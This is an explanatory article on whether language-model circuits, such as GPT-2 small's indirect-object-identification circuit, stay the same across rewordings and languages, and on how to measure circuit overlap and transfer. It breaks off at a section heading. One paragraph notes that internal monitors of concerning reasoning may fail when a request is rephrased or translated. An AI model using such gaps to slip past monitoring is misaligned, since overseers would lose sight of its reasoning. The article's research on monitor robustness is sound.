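# Invariance of language model mechanisms across paraphrases, prompt formats and languages

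## What it means for a mechanism to survive a change of wording

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside a neural network produces what the network does. In work on language models, researchers usually pick one behaviour, generate a set of short prompts that bring it out, and look for the internal parts that produce it. The prompts tend to look alike because most come from a few templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks that a script fills with names, places or numbers.

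A competent model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It should do the same for "Then, John and Mary had a lot of fun at the store. John gave a drink to", for a French translation of either prompt, and for a direct question about who got the drink. A person would say that all of these prompts call for the same answer. Does the model compute that answer in the same way each time?

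Correct answers under both wordings don't show that a model used the same mechanism, because different procedures can give the same output. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built a toy case in which a model must decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One way is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, ..., 10. Another is to count, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include all of them. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six small models, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 variants reached at least 96% accuracy, but comparing their internal activations separated the two procedures. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs.

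### Components, circuits and features

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, and circuit research largely uses the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

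Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks do this reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and copies some of what it reads at the heavily weighted positions to the current position. An MLP block works within a single position. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. "Head 9.9" is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

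A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges link each component to the later ones that use its output. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a given set of prompts.

To find a mechanism, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the standard technique with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the saved value. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, that block carries information about which landmark the sentence names. They repeat the test for every other block.

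The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. Patching every edge separately is slow in a large model, so many studies use edge attribution, which estimates all the effects from a few passes through the model.

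The choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre exposes the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while swapping the English prompt for the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" exposes the parts that encode the language and would miss any fact-recall components that the two languages share. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them, a restriction that applies to every claim about a circuit even if the paper doesn't repeat it.

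Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything else, which means replacing the outside activations with averages or with values from corrupted prompts. The share of the behaviour that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated one. Scores can also fall outside that range.

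A circuit with high faithfulness may contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran a discovery algorithm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. Circuits found on either task alone failed on the other, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. The single circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Someone who thought the dataset contained only one task would not have noticed a problem from these scores. The same could happen with a dataset that mixes two wordings.

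Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and a single neuron inside an MLP block typically responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore describe mechanisms in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that each respond to a recognisable property of the text. A sparse autoencoder learns features by encoding and then reconstructing the activations at one location in the model, with only a few features active at a time. A transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it, takes an MLP block's inputs and reconstructs its outputs, so it can replace the block. Learned features can vary between training runs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the active transcoder features in late layers nearly coincide with single MLP neurons, while the others vary more from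 run to run. A comparison of two prompts should therefore at least use the same trained transcoder for both.

### The original circuit for indirect object identification

The Mary and John sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the subject, John, appears twice and the correct answer is the indirect object, Mary, who appears once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small solves this task, and much of the later work on rewording starts from that result.

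The sentences came from 15 prompt templates, each with an ABBA version that names the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave ... to") and a BABA version that names the subject first ("John and Mary ... John gave ... to"). Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice, and output what is left. Wang and colleagues argued that attention heads carry it out roughly like this:

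1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads (3.0 and 0.1 among them) attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads such as 5.5 and 6.9 arrive at the same information by a detour. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already marked the token after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads match on the mark.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and pass on two pieces of information: which name repeats, and where it first stood.
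3. Also at "to", three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition heads have lowered their attention to "John", so "Mary" is what they copy.

In step 2, position matters more than the name. When Wang and colleagues inverted each piece of information separately, the logit difference was about 2.31 times a position term plus 0.99 times a name term, where each term is +1 for the original information and −1 for inverted information.

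The full circuit has 26 heads. Besides those above, it includes two negative name movers that make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers that take over when the regular ones fail. Researchers found the backups by accident, when knocking out all three regular name movers cut the logit difference by only 5%.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head was ablated. But it was incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The gap in logit difference reached 3.09, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The study also left the MLP blocks mostly unexamined. Its main results are averages over all the prompt templates and both name orders, so they don't show whether each wording relies on the same 26 heads in the same way.

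### Four levels of sameness

Comparing prompts within one model is easier than comparing models. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a head in one model can be matched to a head in another only by criteria such as its function, its depth or when it forms in training. This problem doesn't arise when one model is given two wordings, because the weights are fixed and head 9.9 is the same head whatever the text. Even then, "the same mechanism" can mean at least four things.

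At the coarsest level, two prompts match if the model relies on the same components for both. They match in their edges if those components also feed one another in the same pattern. This is stricter because one head can read from different upstream heads on different prompts.

Signals, the content that passes along edges, are a finer level of description than the edges themselves. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) defines them using the way attention is computed. Before normalisation, a head's attention from position d to position s is the product xᵈᵀ Ω xˢ, where xᵈ and xˢ are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, splits Ω into pairs of directions, with one direction in each pair for each side of the product.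 A candidate signal is whatever one upstream component writes along one of these directions. The method removes candidates, most influential first, until the head stops attending where it did. The removed candidates are the signals.

The fourth level is the abstract algorithm, a procedure that a person could write down, like "drop the repeated name and output the other". It doesn't specify which attention heads carry out the procedure.

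Two sentences from Franco and colleagues show how a match at one level can go with a mismatch at the next:

- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (BABA)
- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (ABBA)

GPT-2 small completes both sentences correctly, and in both, name mover head 9.9 attends from the final "to" to the right name. This step is the same if we only list the components involved, but the signals guiding 9.9's attention differ. In the first sentence, the answer is the second name of the pair. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", head 8.6 writes matching content at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. In the second sentence, the answer is the first name, so that signal could not identify it, and 9.9 responds to more general cues about parallel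 and repeated structure. Many other heads receive similar signals in both name orders, but for 9.9 the combined signals arriving at "to" in the two orders have negative cosine similarity, meaning they point in partly opposite directions.

I treat the labels with some caution because a language model wrote them, another pass graded them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 small signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description. The negative cosine similarity does not depend on the labels, so I trust it more than the explanation involving second items.

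Whether the two sentences share an algorithm depends on how finely one describes it. "Output the name that does not repeat" fits both, but "find the second item of the pair" fits only one. For a related reason, Sun and Toneva tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction. They show that without one, definitions of equivalence give pathological results.

Just as circuits with the same components may carry different signals, circuits with different edges may implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a plain copying task from five Pythia models, changing only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges. Yet the edges specific to one frequency group also improved performance on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core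 shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Even repeated runs on tokens from the same group returned different edges. When several routes through a model are equally good, a search algorithm has to keep some and drop others, and a small change in the input can change which ones it keeps. A difference in edges may therefore come from the search rather than from a difference in mechanism.

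### Which changes leave the task alone

The relevant changes of wording are meant to change how a prompt looks without changing what it asks. They include using synonyms or new sentence frames, reordering names or clauses, replacing an instruction with worked examples, changing the answer format, changing the chat template (the special tokens and role labels that wrap messages for a chat model), and translating the prompt.

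The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it preserves a prompt's meaning. In another of the Colosseum examples from Heimersheim and Nanda, changing one word switches the answer between the city and the country where the building is located. The Italian version changes nearly every word, but the fact needed to complete it is the same. In IOI, replacing the last "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from Mary to John.

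It can be hard to tell whether a change to a prompt alters only the wording or also the task. Rai and colleagues note that a task in circuit research is a human-defined idea that only a dataset makes precise. They treat passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences with single letters for names as variants of indirect object identification (IOI), because the relation between input and correct output stays the same. Someone could fairly object that adding a third person also gives the model more to do.

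An experiment in the original IOI study shows that whether an edit changes only the wording can depend on how the task is described. Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. A human reader still answers "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so a procedure that drops repeated names has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these sentences, against 0.7% normally and only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. "Name the person who is not the subject of the last clause" and "name the person mentioned once" give the same answer on all 15 original templates, but the insertion preserves only the first task.

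Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider two definitions of a task in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The informal one is a collection of prompts that a person could handle with one unified algorithm. The other is a collection of samples that engage the same circuit in the model. The second definition is easier to apply and may be useful for steering, but it makes invariance trivial, because any rewording that changed the circuit would by definition have changed the task. Testing whether a mechanism survives rewording therefore requires some other way to define the task, which in practice is a human judgement that two prompts ask for the same thing.

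### Why the answer matters

An explanation built on one kind of prompt may apply only to that kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers individual prompts. They call their cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in one context. They suspect but cannot guarantee that these mechanisms operate in other contexts. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

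Invariance matters in practice for steering, meaning deliberate changes to a model's behaviour through its internals, because an intervention that works on the prompts tested may fail on a template that nobody tried. Wu and colleagues found that different prompt templates for the same task activate different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and concluded that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach. In one case, they took a circuit for encouraging plural verbs from one sentence and patched it in another, and the model favoured singular verbs. That is a single case, and both models are small and old. Wu and colleagues also grant that earlier interventions on circuits improved benchmark scores.

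Monitoring can also fail when the wording changes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes flag concerning reasoning steps that are not clear from a model's responses. A monitor that checks for such a step depends on it keeping the same internal form when a user rephrases the request or writes it in another language. If the monitor checks whether a particular feature is active, only that feature has to survive the rewording, but if it checks a particular edge, both components and the connection between them have to stay in use.

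## Measuring how far two circuits overlap

Researchers usually measure how much of a circuit survives a change of wording by finding one circuit for each wording and counting the edges the two share. They score every edge on the original prompts and again on the reworded ones, typically by edge attribution averaged over hundreds of examples. For each wording, they keep the k edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign at this step because an edge that pushes against the right answer is also part of how the model behaves.

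The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, and it can be computed over nodes or edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) calls edge overlap the stricter of the two. For example, if one circuit connects heads by the edges 1→3 and 2→4, and another by 1→4 and 2→3, their node overlap is 1 and their edge overlap is 0. The reverse can't happen, because circuits with the same edges also have the same nodes at the ends of those edges.

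If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their edges, their Jaccard overlap is s/(2 − s), so sharing half gives only 0.33. Unequal sizes lower it further. For example, a 200-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one scores 0.2. For this reason, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also reports the intersection over the minimum, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller circuit. For circuits for three string-editing tasks (reverse, swap and shift), the Jaccard overlap was 0.36 to 0.42 and the intersection over the minimum was about 0.60. Most of that gap comes from how the two measures are scaled, since equal-sized circuits with those Jaccard values would share 53% to 59% of their nodes.

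### Chance level and split-half ceiling

An overlap means little until we know what unrelated circuits would score. Suppose a model has N edges and someone draws two circuits of k edges at random. Each edge in the first circuit has probability k/N of also being in the second, so the expected number of shared edges is k × k/N = k²/N. The union then has about 2k − k²/N edges, and dividing one by the other gives

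J ≈ (k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

This is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. For circuits of unequal sizes k₁ and k₂, the expected intersection is k₁k₂/N.

Suppose a model has N = 32,000 edges, close to the 32,491 that Mahale (2026) counts in GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The circuits for the original and reworded prompts have k = 1,000 edges each and share 700 of them. Their union has 1,300 edges, so the overlap is 700/1,300 = 0.54. Two random circuits of this size would share about 31 edges and score 0.016.

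The overlap is 34 times the chance level but well short of 1. To see how much of the shortfall comes from the rewording, researchers can split the original prompts into two random halves, find a circuit on each half, and compare the two circuits. Both halves have the same wording, so any difference between the circuits comes from the sample of prompts. If this split-half ceiling is 0.65, the circuits share about 788 of their 1,000 edges. Changing the sample alone then reduces the number of shared edges by 212, and changing the wording reduces it by another 88.

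*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares how vision-language models handle text and image versions of a task, rescales each overlap so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1. If the split-half ceiling replaces identical circuits as the top of the scale, the score is (0.54 − 0.016) / (0.65 − 0.016) ≈ 0.82. The reworded circuit's overlap is therefore 82% of the way from chance to the highest overlap expected from the data.

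The ceiling, meaning the overlap between circuits traced on two halves of the same dataset, varies a lot between models. Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in models that rate texts. They randomly split each dataset in half ten times and compared the top 100 edges from each half. For ratings of Yelp reviews, the average edge overlap was 77.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 22.4% in Gemma-3-12B. Chance overlap was below 7% throughout. An overlap of 30% between two wordings would therefore suggest a large change in Qwen's circuit, but in Gemma it would be above the ceiling.

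The ceiling can be low even if the model itself isn't erratic. In Gemma-3-27B, circuits from the two halves of a grammar-rating dataset overlapped by 33.6% when measured by edges but 65.4% when measured by nodes. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that a larger model has several equivalent routes through the same components, and that different routes rank highest on each half of the data. This explanation fits the numbers, but the overlaps alone can't show that the routes are equivalent.

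The ceiling also depends on the amount of data. On Yelp, Gemma-3-12B's ceiling rose from 22.4% with 145 prompt pairs to 46.5% with 500. A split-half ceiling compares circuits found on half the prompts, so it will tend to be too low for circuits found on full datasets. It is safer to compare the circuit from half of the original prompts with the circuit from an equal number of reworded ones.

### Comparing scores instead of sets

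Keeping only the top k edges discards information. With k = 1,000, the edge ranked 1,001st is ignored even if its score is almost the same as that of the edge ranked 1,000th. One alternative that needs no cutoff is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the edges under each condition and measures how well the two rankings agree. However, it gives thousands of unimportant edges the same weight as the few with large effects.

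Rank-biased overlap also compares rankings but gives more weight to agreement near the top. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found that repeated extractions from the same model checkpoint had a Jaccard overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. By the chance formula, a baseline of 0.75 means that each selection includes about six sevenths of the candidates, so almost any two selections will overlap heavily. Rank-biased overlap can help in such cases. It was 0.86 to 0.88 and stayed above its own random baseline.

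Researchers can also score only the attention heads, arrange the scores in a grid of layers by heads, and correlate the grids from two conditions. For GPT-2 small, each grid has 144 scores. The grid doesn't show which heads feed into which others, so the correlation is closer to a measure of node overlap than of edge overlap.

Correlations need a noise ceiling too, and there is standard arithmetic for it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it on a different problem, how irrelevant context changes a model's answers. If scores from two halves of the data correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full-data scores as ρ = 2r/(1 + r). Noise then shrinks the correlation between two conditions:

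observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

If the split-half correlation is 0.6 in both conditions, each head map has a reliability of 0.75. Even if the true maps were identical, we would expect the measured ones to correlate at only 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.60 would therefore suggest a true correlation of 0.80.

Researchers also compare the signals that pass along an edge, which none of these measures covers. For instance, they take the cosine similarity between the signals that reach the same head on two prompts. This can reveal differences that a count of shared components would miss, such as the one in head 9.9 between the two name orders of the IOI task.

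Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns rank correlation into a formal definition of stability. Instead of a set of edges, Sun uses a "soft circuit", a function c that gives each edge e the average change in a performance measure L when someone ablates that edge:

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(full model)]

Sun then divides a task into subtasks s, each with its own soft circuit c_s, and chooses a similarity measure K, which is Spearman's correlation in all the experiments. Two subtasks s and s′ are α-equivalent if K(c_s, c_s′) ≥ α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if the average similarity between the circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks is above ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

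Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by how many digits each of the two numbers has, from one to eight. At α = 0.4, all 64 fell into a single cluster. At 0.6 there were roughly five, and sums with a longer first number had separated from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%, even though addition gives the same result in either order. Whether Gemma-2-2B has one addition circuit or roughly five therefore depends on α, and the definition gives no way to choose α.

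Another of Sun's experiments comes closer to testing rewording. Adding parentheses to a Boolean expression that contains only "not" and a truth value can't change the answer. In phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter Microsoft model, Sun measured circuit similarity among expressions with parentheses, among those without, and across the two groups. Similarity was significantly lower across the groups than within them. The within-group comparisons serve the same purpose as a split-half ceiling. The parentheses also cut performance by 40%, so this is another case where the model didn't handle both wordings equally well.

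### Differences that come from the analysis

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it varies. They ran EAP-IG, a widely used form of edge attribution, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a date range with a later year. They varied the data in three ways and averaged the overlap between the resulting circuits:

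| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement, 100 times | 0.561 |
| New datasets from the same broader distribution | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that paraphrasing matters less than resampling. The last row averages over fewer tasks because there were no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement. Resampling with replacement also leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and repeats others, which makes it a harsher test than drawing a new dataset of the same size. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, and there paraphrasing made about as much difference as new data did.

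Some of these circuits were also tiny. Those found for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct under different settings had between 3 and 33 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but a fixed threshold is much harder to meet with six edges than with a thousand.

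Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP, a faster gradient-based estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and a small difference in score can then determine whether an edge passes the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

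One circuit per wording is too few to compare wordings reliably. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits for copying rare and common tokens, and found that circuits from the same frequency group overlapped more than circuits from different groups, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. If one pair of each kind were picked at random, the same-group pair would have the higher overlap 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Detecting the gap reliably took two to five extractions per group.

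Changing how to corrupt and ablate can change a circuit far more than resampling does. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, on greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how EAP-IG aggregates scores and what it patches in produced circuits with an overlap of 0.086. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.04. The model was the same every time, so the low overlap can't mean that its weights implement something different.

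Much of the disagreement between circuits comes from differences in size. The interaction between ablation method and corrupted prompts explained 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a log scale), and sizes ran from 10 edges to 10,000. Of the circuits, 2,492 had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000. Pairs with one of each make up 18% of all comparisons, and their overlap can't exceed 0.001 even if the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one. Size doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since agreement about which prompts the circuits got right was barely above chance even among circuits of the same size.

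A comparison between wordings should therefore use the same settings and the same k for both. The corruption can still differ, because each wording needs its own corrupted version. If the original is corrupted by swapping a name and the paraphrase by swapping a whole phrase, the two experiments measure different things.

Rewording a prompt also shifts its tokens. This is a problem for methods that score each edge separately at each token position, because the twelfth token of one sentence may have no counterpart in its paraphrase. Feldhus and colleagues rank the position-specific edges first, then merge those with the same sender and receiver before computing the overlap. This makes prompts of different lengths comparable, but it hides any change in where a component acts. For example, a head that attends to the subject in one wording and the object in another would count as a match.

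### Reducing the noise with CEAP

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG moves the model's input in n equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. At each step t it records gₜ, the gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation a on the edge, and it averages these gradients:

EAP-IG score = ((aₙ − a₀) / n) × Σ gₜ

Wu and colleagues point out that this weights every step equally, even though the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that actually took place in that step:

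CEAP score = Σ gₜ × (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)

Both sums run from t = 0 to n − 1, and the score of an edge adds up the scores of all the activations it carries. A made-up example with two steps shows how the methods can disagree:

| | Activation at start, middle and end | Gradient in each step | EAP-IG | CEAP | True effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 0, 0.9, 1 | 2, then 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
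| Edge B | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.2, then 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG can rank an edge below a less important one, even when the output is a sum of separate branches. They also prove that conductance never does this in this additive case, a property they call additive order preservation. Transformers also combine branches in ways that aren't sums, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that conductance ranks their edges correctly. Wu and colleagues argue that the additive case is still informative because the residual stream is a sum.

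They tested the method on three tasks with four GPT-2 and Pythia models, running each prompt template separately because circuits differ between templates. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000, found a circuit for each sample, and averaged the six pairwise overlaps. CEAP's overlaps were higher than those of EAP-IG or about equal, with similar faithfulness. Where CEAP's overlaps are higher, circuits vary less between samples of the same wording, so a real difference between wordings is easier to tell from noise.

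### The unrelated-task baseline

Two circuits can also overlap because the model uses the same components for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

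A high overlap between circuits need not mean that the model uses a consistent mechanism specific to the task. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, about ten times the 0.05 that the chance formula would predict if each circuit held a tenth of the components.

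In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. The shared components may do general processing used for every prompt. Li and Subramani also note that a whole MLP block is a coarse unit, so two tasks can use different features inside the same block and still count as sharing it.

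Measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, EAP-IG and another attribution method, relevance patching, produced circuits that overlapped by only 0.23, less than EAP-IG circuits for different tasks did. Relevance patching also gave a somewhat larger specificity gap, 5.4 points. A baseline from one method therefore can't be used in a comparison made with the other.

Individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but only 3.9% of an example's neuron circuit also appeared in the task's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. With such small units, the overlap between two wordings may be low only because any two examples of the same wording also overlap little. The split-half ceiling is therefore especially important for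 neurons and features, while the unrelated-task baseline matters more for whole components.

Overlap scores can fall closer to zero when they count the edges between components rather than the components themselves (nodes). In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Edge overlap is higher between related tasks. Feldhus and colleagues report 24% to 49% between different rating tasks.

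Wu and colleagues needed such a baseline when they studied models trained to have mostly zero weights. As the weights became sparser, circuits overlapped more between prompt templates, but they also overlapped more between different tasks. The overlap between tasks rose to about the level of the overlap between templates on one of their two coding tasks, so the increase between templates may not mean that the model was merging its circuits.

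In the worked example, the circuit for the reworded prompts overlapped with the original by 0.54, against a ceiling of 0.65. If circuits for an unrelated task overlap with the original by 0.10, the score of 0.54 is about 80% of the way from that baseline to the ceiling. If they overlap by 0.45, it is only 44% of the way.

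## Testing whether one circuit can do another's work

The overlap between two circuits doesn't reliably show whether they do the same thing. In one case from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a circuit found by EAP contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit, yet its faithfulness was 0%. On subject-verb agreement, an EAP circuit overlapped heavily with one found by activation patching but performed much worse, probably because it was missing one edge from the input to the first MLP block. Two circuits can also both do the task while having few edges in common.

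A more direct test, called cross-condition transfer, is to find a circuit using prompts in one wording, ablate the rest of the model, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains on prompts in the other wording.

### Several valid circuits for one computation

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a very small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. Larger networks had more valid explanations, while networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer. Language models are much larger but also do many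 more tasks, so it isn't obvious whether they would have more or fewer valid explanations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method learns which edges to keep, sets the rest to zero, and adds a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit it has already found. For IOI, it returned circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored the correct name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two circuits and about twice the chance level. Even without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starting points all shared only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one run.

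I don't think this shows that GPT-2 small normally uses all of these circuits. A search over so many edges can find a subnetwork that works in isolation even if the full model doesn't use it. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit therefore could not take over from the first.

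They also found a circuit of only three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. The head receives the content it copies but no input that determines where it attends, so it presumably attends evenly to all positions. Wang and colleagues had classed 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the scores of the names it reads. With even attention, it would lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the full model may not use.

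### The transfer shortfall

Suppose Dᵢ and Dⱼ are sets of prompts in two wordings, and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on them. Let f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) be the faithfulness of the first circuit on the second wording, with every term of the faithfulness formula measured on prompts from Dⱼ. Rai and colleagues compare this with the faithfulness of the circuit found on Dⱼ itself. The difference is the transfer shortfall:

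Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Both terms use the same test prompts and the same normalisation, so a harder wording doesn't automatically produce a shortfall.

A small shortfall can still come from the particular prompts in the test set. To estimate this noise, Rai and colleagues drew two resamples, with replacement, from a 200-prompt test set and scored the same circuit on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute difference between the two scores as the noise floor. They count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two wordings' floors. The median floor was 5.6 points, where a point is 0.01 of faithfulness. They excluded one pair with a floor of about 122 points. The floor was that high because the ablated model scored almost as well as the full model, which left the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero.

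If transfer succeeds in both directions, the circuits are interchangeable on these prompts, even if their edges differ. If it succeeds in only one direction, the circuit that transfers may include the other mechanism, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues count only failure in both directions as strong evidence that the mechanisms are distinct.

The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between repeated circuit searches, which can be larger. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that name the subject first scored 0.89 on prompts with an extra filler sentence, while the circuit found on those filler prompts scored only 0.56 on them. If the search reliably found the best circuit of a given size, a circuit found on other prompts shouldn't score 33 points higher. The noise floors for GPT-2 small on IOI were all below 10 points,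 too small to explain this gap.

### Transfer between variants of four tasks

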